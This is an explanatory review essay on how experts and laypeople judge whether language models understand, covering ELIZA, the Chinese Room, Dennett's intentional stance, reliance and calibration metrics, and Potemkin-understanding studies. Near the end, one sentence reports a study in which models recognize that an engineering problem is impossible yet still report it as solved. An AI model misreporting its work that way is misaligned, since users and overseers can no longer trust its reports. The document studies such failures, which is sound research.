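# Do experts and laypeople differ in how well they judge machine understanding?

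## What is attributed, and who counts as an expert

People who talk to a chatbot usually form an opinion of how much it understands. They may state it ("it knew what I meant") or only act on it, by following the advice without checking. Both are attributions of understanding, meaning judgments that a system understands or reasons. Over-attribution is crediting a system with an ability it lacks, and under-attribution is denying it one it has. Experts might make fewer of these mistakes than laypeople, or just different ones. This matters because organizations tend to put experts in charge of checking what AI systems do.

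Suppose a nurse and her brother ask a chatbot whether their father, who takes tablets for high blood pressure, can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot advises against regular use, explains that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of the tablets and strain the kidneys, and asks whether he also takes a diuretic. The nurse would have asked about the diuretic herself, and she concludes that the program understood the problem. Her brother, who trains language models for a living, thinks it just produced the kind of sentences that usually follow such a question. Neither asked a second question before judging the program, she by the content of its answer and he by the mechanism that produced it.

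*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a language model as a network of simple computing units. Developers adjust the strengths of the connections between these units over an enormous body of text until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers makes the model respond to requests instead of just continuing text.

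The most advanced models are also trained to write out steps before they answer. This reasoning text, which developers call a chain of thought, lets models solve multi-step problems that they cannot solve in one pass. It also looks like a record of thinking, but its usefulness doesn't show that it is one. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that training on nonsensical steps can even improve a model's results.

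### ELIZA

People have been having the same argument as the nurse and her brother for sixty years. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at MIT that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. It scanned each sentence for keywords and gave priority to the highest-ranked ones; the largest script had about 50. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" could outrank "I", and the program would ask who in particular the person was thinking of.

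A template then split the sentence into pieces, and another rule reassembled some of them. Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA found "you" and "me", discarded everything before "you", and put whatever came between the two words into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other verb in that position the same way. When a sentence contained no keyword, the program typed something like "Please go on", or brought back an earlier remark containing "my", which gave an impression of memory.

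Weizenbaum chose a therapist as ELIZA's role because patients assume that a therapist's remarks have a purpose. If a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and says "Tell me about boats", the patient does not think the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats. People who typed to ELIZA made the same assumption and attributed to it background knowledge, insight and reasoning that it lacked. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a human. Others knew it was a program but still grew attached to it, which Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cite as evidence of how readily people find meaning in a machine's words. Some users wanted to be alone with it, which gave IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* its title.

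*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the ELIZA effect, named after the program, as people's readiness to see understanding and agency in any machine that talks or acts even slightly like a person. The term covers only over-attribution. The opposite tendency, sometimes called the AI effect, is to stop counting a skill as intelligence once a machine has it.

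Weizenbaum wrote that programs could "dazzle even the most experienced observer" until someone explained their inner workings in plain language. The observer would then think "I could have written that" and see the program as a curio rather than as intelligent. This is an early argument for expecting technical knowledge to improve judgment. It was a good argument for ELIZA, because a patient reader of the paper could work out nearly any of the program's replies by hand.

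Nobody can do that with a large language model. Mitchell and Krakauer note that even the researchers who build these networks have limited intuitions about systems of such scale. Knowing the general mechanism also tells us less than it seems to. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens because developers trained it to do so. That inference leaves out the later rounds of training and mistakes the training goal for a full description of what the network ended up doing. The brother in the example comes close to this fallacy despite his own training.

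### Competence, reasoning, understanding and experience

"It understood the problem" can mean several things. The speaker may mean only that the system did the task well, which is competence. She may mean that it reasoned, reaching its conclusion by steps that would also have worked on other material. She may mean that it understood what the words were about. Or she may mean, at least in part, that it consciously experienced the conversation. In both people and machines, some of these can be present without the others.

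A system can show competence on a reasoning test without reasoning. BERT, a language model from 2018, came close to human performance on a test that involved picking the statement that fitted a short argument. One argument held that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and the choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Mitchell and Krakauer recount that researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped give away the correct answer. When the researchers rebuilt the test so that these cues no longer helped, BERT did no better than random guessing.

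That result no longer describes current systems. Models now write valid step-by-step proofs for competition mathematics, which they couldn't do by relying on giveaway words. Millière and Buckner add that the same models can still get variations on trick questions wrong, such as whether a kilogram of metal outweighs a kilogram of feathers, though the study they cite dates from 2023. The general lesson has held up better than the examples. A high score is evidence of an underlying ability, but that evidence can be overturned.

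People can also reason about something without understanding it. A student can solve an equation with no idea of what it describes, and Mitchell and Krakauer recall the old complaint that physicists can calculate with quantum mechanics without knowing what is going on. Experience and understanding can occur separately too. A newborn baby presumably feels hunger but understands almost nothing, while a chemist born without a sense of smell can understand why skunks stink. Critics of language models often point to cases like the chemist's, such as a model that uses the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt one. Whether that shows a lack of understanding or only a lack of sensation depends on what understanding is.

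Researchers switch between these four as easily as the nurse does. They regularly cite surveys about consciousness and experiments on trust in arguments about whether people overrate machine understanding, so it helps to check what the participants in each study rated.

### What understanding would take

By the late 1970s, some AI researchers believed their programs already understood a little language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. One such program, from Roger Schank's group at Yale, answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burned and that he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger.

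In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols by their shape. He follows the rules to answer questions in Chinese, and his answers read like a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program cannot be sufficient for understanding.

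The best-known objection is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. An opponent can reply that the man now contains two systems, one of which understands Chinese without his knowing it. Searle says this begs the question, but his own reply, that the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which, begs it about as much.

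Searle's argument implies that a language model understands nothing. He grants that people understand to different degrees (his French is better than his German) but insists that a computer's understanding is zero. He names ELIZA as one of the programs to which his argument applies. On this view, any attribution of literal understanding to a chatbot is over-attribution, and no performance could show otherwise, so the question about the diuretic is irrelevant.

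The computational linguists Bender and Koller reach a conclusion similar to Searle's, but their argument concerns what a system can learn rather than what happens when a program runs. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding is then the process of getting from e to i. A model trained on text alone is given only the expressions, so it can't learn which intents they connect to, however much text it is trained on.

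Bender and Koller's illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns to predict one speaker's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It can keep up small talk. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", and she may accept this as meaningful, but only because she supplies all the meaning herself. When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

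Today's chatbots handle such requests far better. This is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument, which covers only systems trained purely on form. They conceded that a system might learn something about meaning from images, or from data that spell out how pieces of text relate in meaning, and today's chatbots have had years of such additions. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo that training on human preferences selects internal states partly for factual accuracy, and so can give those states the function of representing the world.

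Other philosophers question the premise that words get their meaning from a link each speaker must make anew. A person can refer to a historical figure she knows almost nothing about, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to that figure, and perhaps a model's words inherit their reference in the same way. There is also experimental evidence from a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a map of the board in the model's internal states and changed its next move by flipping a square on that map. Later work suggests that the model relied on many local rules of thumb instead of one coherent picture of the game. So the unqualified "no" from 2020 may still be right about a system that has seen only text, but it is much less secure for the products people use now.

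Both arguments look for something behind the behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead started from the behavior and asked how an observer could best predict it. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses the example of a chess computer. An observer can predict its moves from its physics (the physical stance), from its program (the design stance), or by assuming that it wants to win and asking what a rational player would do (the intentional stance). Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. A player could refuse to treat such a machine as a rational opponent, but would then lose to it.

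In 1971 Dennett left open whether such a machine really has beliefs. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) goes further, arguing that anything whose behavior the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. Dennett writes more about belief than understanding, but his account extends naturally to understanding. On this account, a language model understands tax law to the extent that one can predict its answers by assuming that it does. If its answers change when someone rewords the question, as Millière and Buckner note that they often do, the prediction fails and the attribution loses support. One worry is that this standard is too low, since Dennett's own examples include a thermostat that comes to believe the room is warm enough. Its advantage is that anyone can check an attribution of understanding by testing the predictions that follow from it.

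Graded functional accounts also focus on what a system can do, but they require more than predictability. Weizenbaum gave the core of such an account when he wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, not whether he can keep a conversation going. ELIZA failed this test because it discarded nearly everything its users typed. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a general framework in which the evaluator chooses the questions, the acceptable answers and the explanations to request. The verdict can therefore vary by subject, and one model might do well on drug interactions and badly on family quarrels.

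Mitchell and Krakauer measured machine understanding against the compact causal models of the world that let people predict, generalize, consider what would have happened otherwise and explain themselves to others. They found only limited signs of this in the models of 2022. They also allowed that a machine might rely on a vast store of correlations and understand in a different way from humans. Four years later, Millière and Buckner saw increasingly suggestive evidence that models can reason in the undemanding sense of applying general procedures to structured information. They found the case tenuous if reasoning requires a subject who takes the premises as grounds for the conclusion.

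The nurse and her brother could therefore both be right, if she follows Dennett and he follows Searle. Evidence can correct either of them only where what they attribute to the chatbot implies something about what it will do next, such as whether it would still mention the diuretic if they phrased the question badly or left out the father's age.

### Kinds of expertise

Expertise in AI evidently does not lead people to agree on whether machines understand. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, wrote after talking with the company's LaMDA model that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that systems of this kind are "doomed to a shallow understanding". Mitchell and Krakauer, who quote both, describe a research community that was split almost evenly at the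 time. One side accused the other of falling for the ELIZA effect, and the other side accused the first of "AI denialism". Knowledge of AI is also only one of the things that "expert" can mean.

A technical expert researches or builds AI systems, like the brother. A subject expert, such as a radiologist, a lawyer or the nurse, has training in the field where people are using the AI. A layperson has neither kind of expertise. Either kind of expert may lack the other's knowledge. The brother can explain how token prediction works but could easily miss a dangerous error about kidneys that the nurse would catch. The nurse may not know that rewording the question could change the answer. Some people are both kinds of expert, such as a doctor who develops diagnostic software, and every technical expert is a layperson in most of the fields where people now use chatbots.

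Experts and laypeople also have jobs that lead them to look at machines differently. Dennett remarked that a chess computer's opponent can sensibly take the intentional stance toward it, its redesigner the design stance, and its repairman the physical stance. A developer who talks about training data and a nurse who talks about what the chatbot "realized" may each be using the description that suits their work. Experiments are needed to determine whether either description leads to better predictions.

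How often someone uses AI is separate from expertise. A layperson may talk to a chatbot for hours every day, while a senior radiologist may never have opened one and an engineer who designs AI chips may rarely do so. Frequent use could improve judgment, because regular users see the system fail. It could also worsen judgment, since regular users read more fluent, agreeable text and may lack the training to notice many of the failures. If a study compares AI professionals with the general public without accounting for how much each group uses AI, its results cannot separate the effects of knowledge from those of use.

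Some evidence suggests that use matters by itself. Millière and Buckner cite a 2024 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which most of the US adults surveyed attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more attributed more. The finding concerns conscious experience, not understanding or competence. It is also unclear from the correlation which came first, since people who already sense a mind in the machine may use it more.

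## How an attribution of understanding can be right or wrong

The nurse can't check whether she was right that the chatbot understood her father's case, as a forecaster can check whether it rained, because there is no agreed test of understanding. To show that a group of people overrates machines, researchers have to compare the group's judgments with something else, usually expert opinion, the system's later behavior, or the decisions that people make with its help. The same person can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

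### Standards for judging the judges

Expert opinion is the easiest standard to apply, but it is circular in a study that tests experts, because they would get a perfect score by definition. If most AI researchers denied that chatbots understand and most of the public affirmed it, the study would count the public as wrong simply for disagreeing with the researchers. The standard also works only when experts agree, and AI researchers were divided on this question in 2022.

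Experts can disagree even when they see the same things. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) recounts that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that part of the cause was a difference in how readily each radiologist called an image abnormal. Two AI researchers could likewise agree on everything a model does and still differ in how much they require before they say it "understands". An average of expert opinions therefore reflects both what the experts have noticed and how demanding they are.

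A study can avoid the circularity by testing different experts from the ones who set the standard. For example, a panel of lawyers could grade a chatbot's answers on contract law, and the study could check whether engineers and laypeople had predicted the grades. But the panel would be judging only whether the answers were correct, which is a measure of competence and may not be one of understanding.

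Another option is to ask people what a system will do and then run it to check. This tests experts and laypeople in the same way, and it fits Dennett's view that an attribution is justified by how well it predicts behavior. Its weakness is that good predictions don't guarantee a correct attribution. Weizenbaum could predict ELIZA's replies without crediting it with any understanding. A layperson might predict a chatbot's replies fairly well by imagining a well-read, eager assistant, which Searle would regard as a useful fiction. The result also depends on which tasks the researcher picks, and on how many attempts and wordings a model must get right before the researcher counts it as able to do a task.

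The last standard is appropriate reliance, where people accept a system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In many experiments, participants give an answer, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists common measures such as the switch fraction, or how often people change their answer to match the advice. A high switch fraction shows that people relied on the AI, but not whether they should have.

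*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme that takes correctness into account. Suppose a lawyer's first answer about a filing deadline is right and the AI's is wrong. She shows correct self-reliance if she keeps her answer and over-reliance if she changes it. If her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, changing it is correct AI reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. Two scores follow:

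- relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right and the AI wrong, the share in which she kept her answer
- relative AI reliance: of the cases where she was wrong and the AI right, the share in which she switched

Both equal 1 for an ideal user. Cases where her first answer matched the AI's don't count, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or agreed with it.

Researchers don't agree on this scheme either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, compares three views that classify the same case differently. If a person and an AI both start out wrong and the person ends up right, that is appropriate reliance under one view, unclassified under another and "beneficial under-reliance" under the third. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition lacks a statistical basis and can lead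 to contradictions. Judging reliance by hindsight can also make a sound decision look like a mistake. If the AI is right about 95% of deadlines, the lawyer is right about 80%, and she can't tell when the AI is wrong, she should follow it every time, but she will look over-reliant whenever it is wrong.

People's reliance on a system is also weak evidence of what they believe about it. A shopkeeper relies on a calculator without thinking it understands arithmetic, and a doctor may ignore good advice because she would be liable if it turned out wrong. Of the three standards, prediction is the most useful for comparing experts with laypeople, provided the attribution is about what the system can do. The rest of this section therefore takes "the model can do this task" as the claim to be judged.

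### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between how confident people are that a system can do a task and how often it succeeds. If a well-calibrated judge gives a system an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, the system will succeed on about 80 of them.

The usual score for such judgments comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. For yes-or-no events, the version in common use today is

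B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of tasks, pᵢ is the judge's stated probability that the model can do task i, and oᵢ is 1 if it can and 0 if it can't. A perfect judge scores 0, and a judge who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Brier's original formula also added the squared error for the opposite outcome, so its values are twice as large.

A judge gains nothing by exaggerating. If she believes the chance is q but states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Brier wanted this property because earlier scoring systems had given forecasters a reason to state something other than what they believed.

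If a model can do 60 of 100 tasks, a judge who gives every task a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, because her estimate matches the model's success rate. But she gives the same chance to adding two numbers as to proving an unsolved conjecture, so her estimates don't help anyone decide which tasks to give the model. Her Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

A second judge divides the same tasks into two groups. She gives the model an 87% chance of doing each of 62 tasks, and it can do 54 of them. She gives it a 16% chance of doing each of the other 38, and it can do 6. She is as well calibrated as the first judge, but her Brier score is 0.12.

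The score can be split into parts that show where this difference comes from:

B = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate, across groups of tasks given the same probability. Resolution measures how far those groups' success rates are from the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The first judge has no miscalibration and no resolution, so the score is 0.24. The second also has no miscalibration, but her resolution of 0.12 lowers her score to 0.12. A third person who gave every task 90% would have a miscalibration of 0.3² = 0.09 and a score of 0.33.

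Brier made the same comparison with ten real forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have scored best by saying 30% each time, which gives 0.42 on the original scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

A layperson can learn a system's overall success rate without knowing anything else about it. If she has read that a model passes 60% of a set of tasks, she can give 60% as her confidence for every task in the set and be perfectly calibrated. A study that reports only average confidence and average success would make her look like an expert.

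### Sensitivity and response bias

In many studies, people answer yes or no instead of giving a probability. Psychologists analyze such answers with signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study how people detect faint sounds and have since applied to medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury verdicts.

The theory assumes that each task gives the judge a weak or strong impression that the model can do it. Tasks that the model can do give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from the two groups overlap because some hard tasks look easy and some easy ones look hard. The judge says yes whenever the impression passes a threshold. A yes to a task that the model can do is a hit. A yes to a task that it can't do is a false alarm, or over-attribution, and a no to a task that it can do is a miss, or under-attribution.

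Stanislaw and Todorov give these formulas for separating how well a judge tells the two groups apart from how readily she says yes:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions from the two groups, and is 0 for a judge who can't tell them apart. Response bias, c, is the distance of the judge's threshold from the midpoint between the two groups. The judge is generally inclined to say yes if c is negative and no if c is positive.

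Suppose three people judge the model that can do 60 of 100 tasks. One of them, a trusting judge, credits it with 54 of the 60 tasks it can do and 24 of the 40 it can't. Her hit rate is 0.90 and her false-alarm rate is 0.60, so d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and c = −½ (1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77. The table adds a skeptic and an informed judge.

| Judge | Credited, of 60 it can do | Credited, of 40 it can't | Under-attributions | Over-attributions | All errors | d′ | c |
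|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 54 | 24 | 6 | 24 | 30 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Skeptical | 33 | 7 | 27 | 7 | 34 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| Informed | 54 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 2.12 | −0.22 |

The skeptic makes 7 over-attributions, and the trusting judge makes 24. If a course on how language models work turned trusting judges into skeptics, it would look successful in a study that counted only over-attributions. But under-attributions would have risen from 6 to 27, and d′ would have barely changed. The course would have made people less willing to attribute understanding without making them better at telling when it is present.

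The informed judge is different. She credits the model with as many of the tasks it can do as the trusting judge does, and with only a third as many of those it can't. No change of threshold could get either of the others there. With a d′ of about 1.05, the best possible threshold still leaves about 29 errors in 100. (The informed judge's yeses and noes are the two piles from the Brier example, so she could be perfectly calibrated as well.)

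The percentage of correct answers doesn't separate ability from strictness. It is 70 for the trusting judge and 66 for the skeptic, so the skeptic looks slightly less able when she is just stricter. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes research on AI tools, where figures for accuracy and for agreement with the AI can hide a change in how much evidence people demand.

The sign of c depends on what is treated as the signal. In studies of human oversight, the signal is often the AI's error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, counts a corrected error as a hit and a change to a true statement as a false alarm. Scoring the three judges that way would leave each d′ unchanged but reverse the sign of each c, so the trusting judge's c would be +0.77.

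The formulas also assume that the impressions in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread. Otherwise, they do not cleanly separate sensitivity from bias. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no answers alone. They need graded ratings. And if a judge credits the model with every task it can do, her hit rate is 1 and z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of tasks in each group. Such corrections can change the result considerably when each person judges only a handful of tasks, as is typical in experiments on AI.

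### What each error costs

Errors are rarely equally serious in practice, although the discussion so far has counted them equally. If the model is choosing drug doses, an over-attribution may injure a patient, while an under-attribution takes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time. If it is suggesting newsletter titles, a bad suggestion does almost no harm, and refusing to use the model wastes more time than using it badly.

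Suppose each under-attribution carries a penalty of 1 and each over-attribution a penalty of k. The total penalty is then 6 + 24k for the trusting judge, 27 + 7k for the skeptic and 6 + 8k for the informed judge. The trusting judge is preferable to the skeptic if k is below 21/17, or about 1.24, and the skeptic is preferable if k is higher. At k = 3, the totals are 78 for the trusting judge, 48 for the skeptic and 30 for the informed judge. An employer can therefore reasonably prefer the skeptic for drug doses and the trusting judge for newsletters, even though neither knows more about the model.

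The informed judge always beats the trusting one, but she doesn't beat everyone at every price. At k = 10 her errors cost 86, against 97 for the skeptic and 60 for someone who refuses to credit the model with anything. She is too lenient for such high stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best threshold. Adapted to this example, and leaving out any extra reward for correct judgments, it is

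β* = (share of tasks it can't do / share it can do) × (cost of over-attribution / cost of under-attribution)

β* is how many times more likely an impression must be on a task the model can do than on one it can't before the judge should say yes. When both kinds of error are equally bad, β* is 0.67, and the informed judge's threshold is almost exactly right. At k = 10, β* is 6.7. If she raised her threshold to match, she would credit the model with about 34 of the 60 tasks it can do and 1 of the 40 it can't, for a total loss of about 36. A judge with the skeptic's sensitivity could not get the loss below about 58 with any threshold, which is hardly better than refusing everything. Greater sensitivity is therefore useful however bad each kind of error is, but the judge has to adjust her threshold to the stakes to benefit from it.

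The first factor in the formula also matters, because models improve. Suppose a new model can do 90 of the 100 tasks and the judges keep their old hit and false-alarm rates. The trusting judge now makes 15 errors, the informed judge 11 and the skeptic about 42. With a model that can do only 20 of the tasks, the trusting judge would make 50 errors and the skeptic 23 at the same rates. A person can therefore become a better or worse judge of AI without changing how she judges. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, similarly concludes that a readiness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

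The same logic applies to people who supervise AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring a system as a signal detection task in which people must notice cues that something is going wrong. A supervisor who flags everything will catch every failure, but whether she is useful depends on how much harm her false alarms do.

### Tests made for humans

All of this assumes that somebody knows which 60 tasks the model can do. Often the evidence is an exam or benchmark, and the judge has to generalize from it to untested tasks. The nurse did this on a small scale, drawing on her experience that people who think to ask about a diuretic know how blood pressure tablets work.

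Whether such an inference holds depends on the test's construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers want to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Benchmarks for "reasoning" also try to measure something that can't be observed directly.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives two reasons why a test designed for humans may not be valid for a language model. The test's designers calibrated it on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and a language model doesn't belong to that population. The trait the test measures may also not exist in the model in the same form, because human traits develop in people with bodies and social lives. A model's score may not predict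 what the same score would predict for a person. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against concluding that a model engages in moral reasoning because it can write about ethical dilemmas.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this worry into a definition and try to measure it. They start from the fact that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has 8 syllables instead of 7 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. That is why a short exam can test a person's grasp of a concept with endless possible uses.

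An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant string of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. Let F_h be the set of all interpretations that humans might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. So a human who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on a keystone but its interpretation is not f*. Each case that it then gets wrong is a "potemkin", named after the villages with fake facades. Human exams are therefore valid for language models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways that humans do.

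In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme and, when asked, correctly answered that its own words did not rhyme. We would expect a person who gave that explanation to find a rhyme.

To see how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by judging whether examples fit a concept, writing examples that met constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit.

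The "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing them. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no judgments right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 equal to chance. The 0.55 is therefore on a different scale from the other two rates. The models got about 28% of the judgments wrong, compared with 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

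In a separate test for incoherence, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and the researchers then asked it in a new conversation which of the two it was. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, which the paper doubles and reports as 0.22. The doubled scores ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.03 for o3-mini, one of the models trained to write out their reasoning before answering.

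The last procedure was automatic. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and rejected its own answer. The overall rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because it doesn't count cases where a model wrongly accepts its own bad answer, which also involve misunderstanding. However, the model had instructions to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning. Some rejections may therefore reflect strict grading or a careless slip, and "misunderstanding" seems too strong a word for those.

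*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the central assumption about people. It argues that a correct definition is a poor keystone even for humans, because students memorize definitions to pass exams and then can't apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct judgments of examples, and models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on using definitions alone.

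The post's other main objection, that nobody gave the same tasks to people, is harder to answer. The researchers reply that humans who understand the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with examples they picked to illustrate the point. Some of the tasks were not easy. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs in a game, with no number repeated and a specified number of outcomes that were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Plenty of economics students who can define Pareto optimality would get that wrong on the first try. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) objects more generally to testing models on problems that most people couldn't reason through without mistakes either.

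The post also criticizes the doubled figures, which do make the results look worse to a casual reader. But it wrongly halves the rates for writing and editing, which were never doubled.

The psychology examples have a further weakness. They came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. When the vote was two to one, a model that gave the minority answer was counted as showing a potemkin, even though the outvoted psychologist could presumably define the bias. For most of the models, the error rate in judging examples was highest in this field, where the correct answers were the most open to dispute. The game theory results are better evidence because the answers are clearer. DeepSeek-R1 had a doubled error rate of only 0.18 for judging game theory examples but still failed at 63% of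 the writing tasks, though that figure is rough because each model had at most nine tasks.

The study shows a real gap between explaining and using a concept, but it doesn't show how much larger the gap is in models than in people. The models it tested are also old, mostly from 2024. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models on tasks about firms competing over where to locate. GPT-5-mini gave the right action in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the condition, and GPT-4.1-mini in 0% to 4%, but both often failed to state the relevant knowledge correctly. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) tested more capable systems, including Claude Opus 5 and others released in 2026, and found that a model may recognize that a problem has no solution but still report it as solved.

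Human tests can also lead people to underestimate a machine. A teacher who saw a model fail the trick question about metal and feathers could wrongly expect it to be hopeless at competition proofs, because a student who made that mistake probably would be. Her experience is a good guide to which mistakes go together in people, but she would have to learn separately which ones go together in a machine.

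## What laypeople attribute to language models

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, describe two dimensions on which people judge minds. Intelligence covers capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory, and experience covers sensations and emotions. A person can attribute one without the other, for example by believing that a mouse feels pain but not that it makes plans. Many people believe that chatbots make plans but not that they feel pain.

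To find the dimensions people use to judge minds, psychologists ask them to rate how much something can, for example, plan, remember, feel joy or feel fear, and then look for ratings that rise and fall together. If people who credit a chatbot with happiness also tend to credit it with hope, regardless of how they rate its memory, then happiness and hope belong to one dimension and memory to another. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner reported this pattern in 2007, and people judge animals and babies this way as well as machines.

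In the summer of 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten states related to intelligence and ten related to experience. The average was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. The states included knowing and reasoning but not understanding, so the intelligence rating is only the study's closest proxy for attributed understanding.

When laypeople say that a language model knows something, they may be crediting it with less than the word suggests. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ratings of "having thoughts" and "holding beliefs" went together with ratings of emotions, not with ratings of reasoning and knowing. On a scale of 1 to 7, five capacities that included reasoning and knowing averaged more than 5, while five that included thoughts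 and beliefs averaged about 2. Philosophers usually hold that nobody can know something without believing it, so these participants were probably using "know" as we do when we say that a phone knows where it is. That sense is closer to competence than to understanding.

### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious

The best-known figure on lay opinion comes from *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), which surveyed 300 US adults in July 2023. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100, and 67% chose a number above 1. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* used the same kind of scale with 1,736 people in Poland, and 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Older and more educated people were slightly more skeptical.

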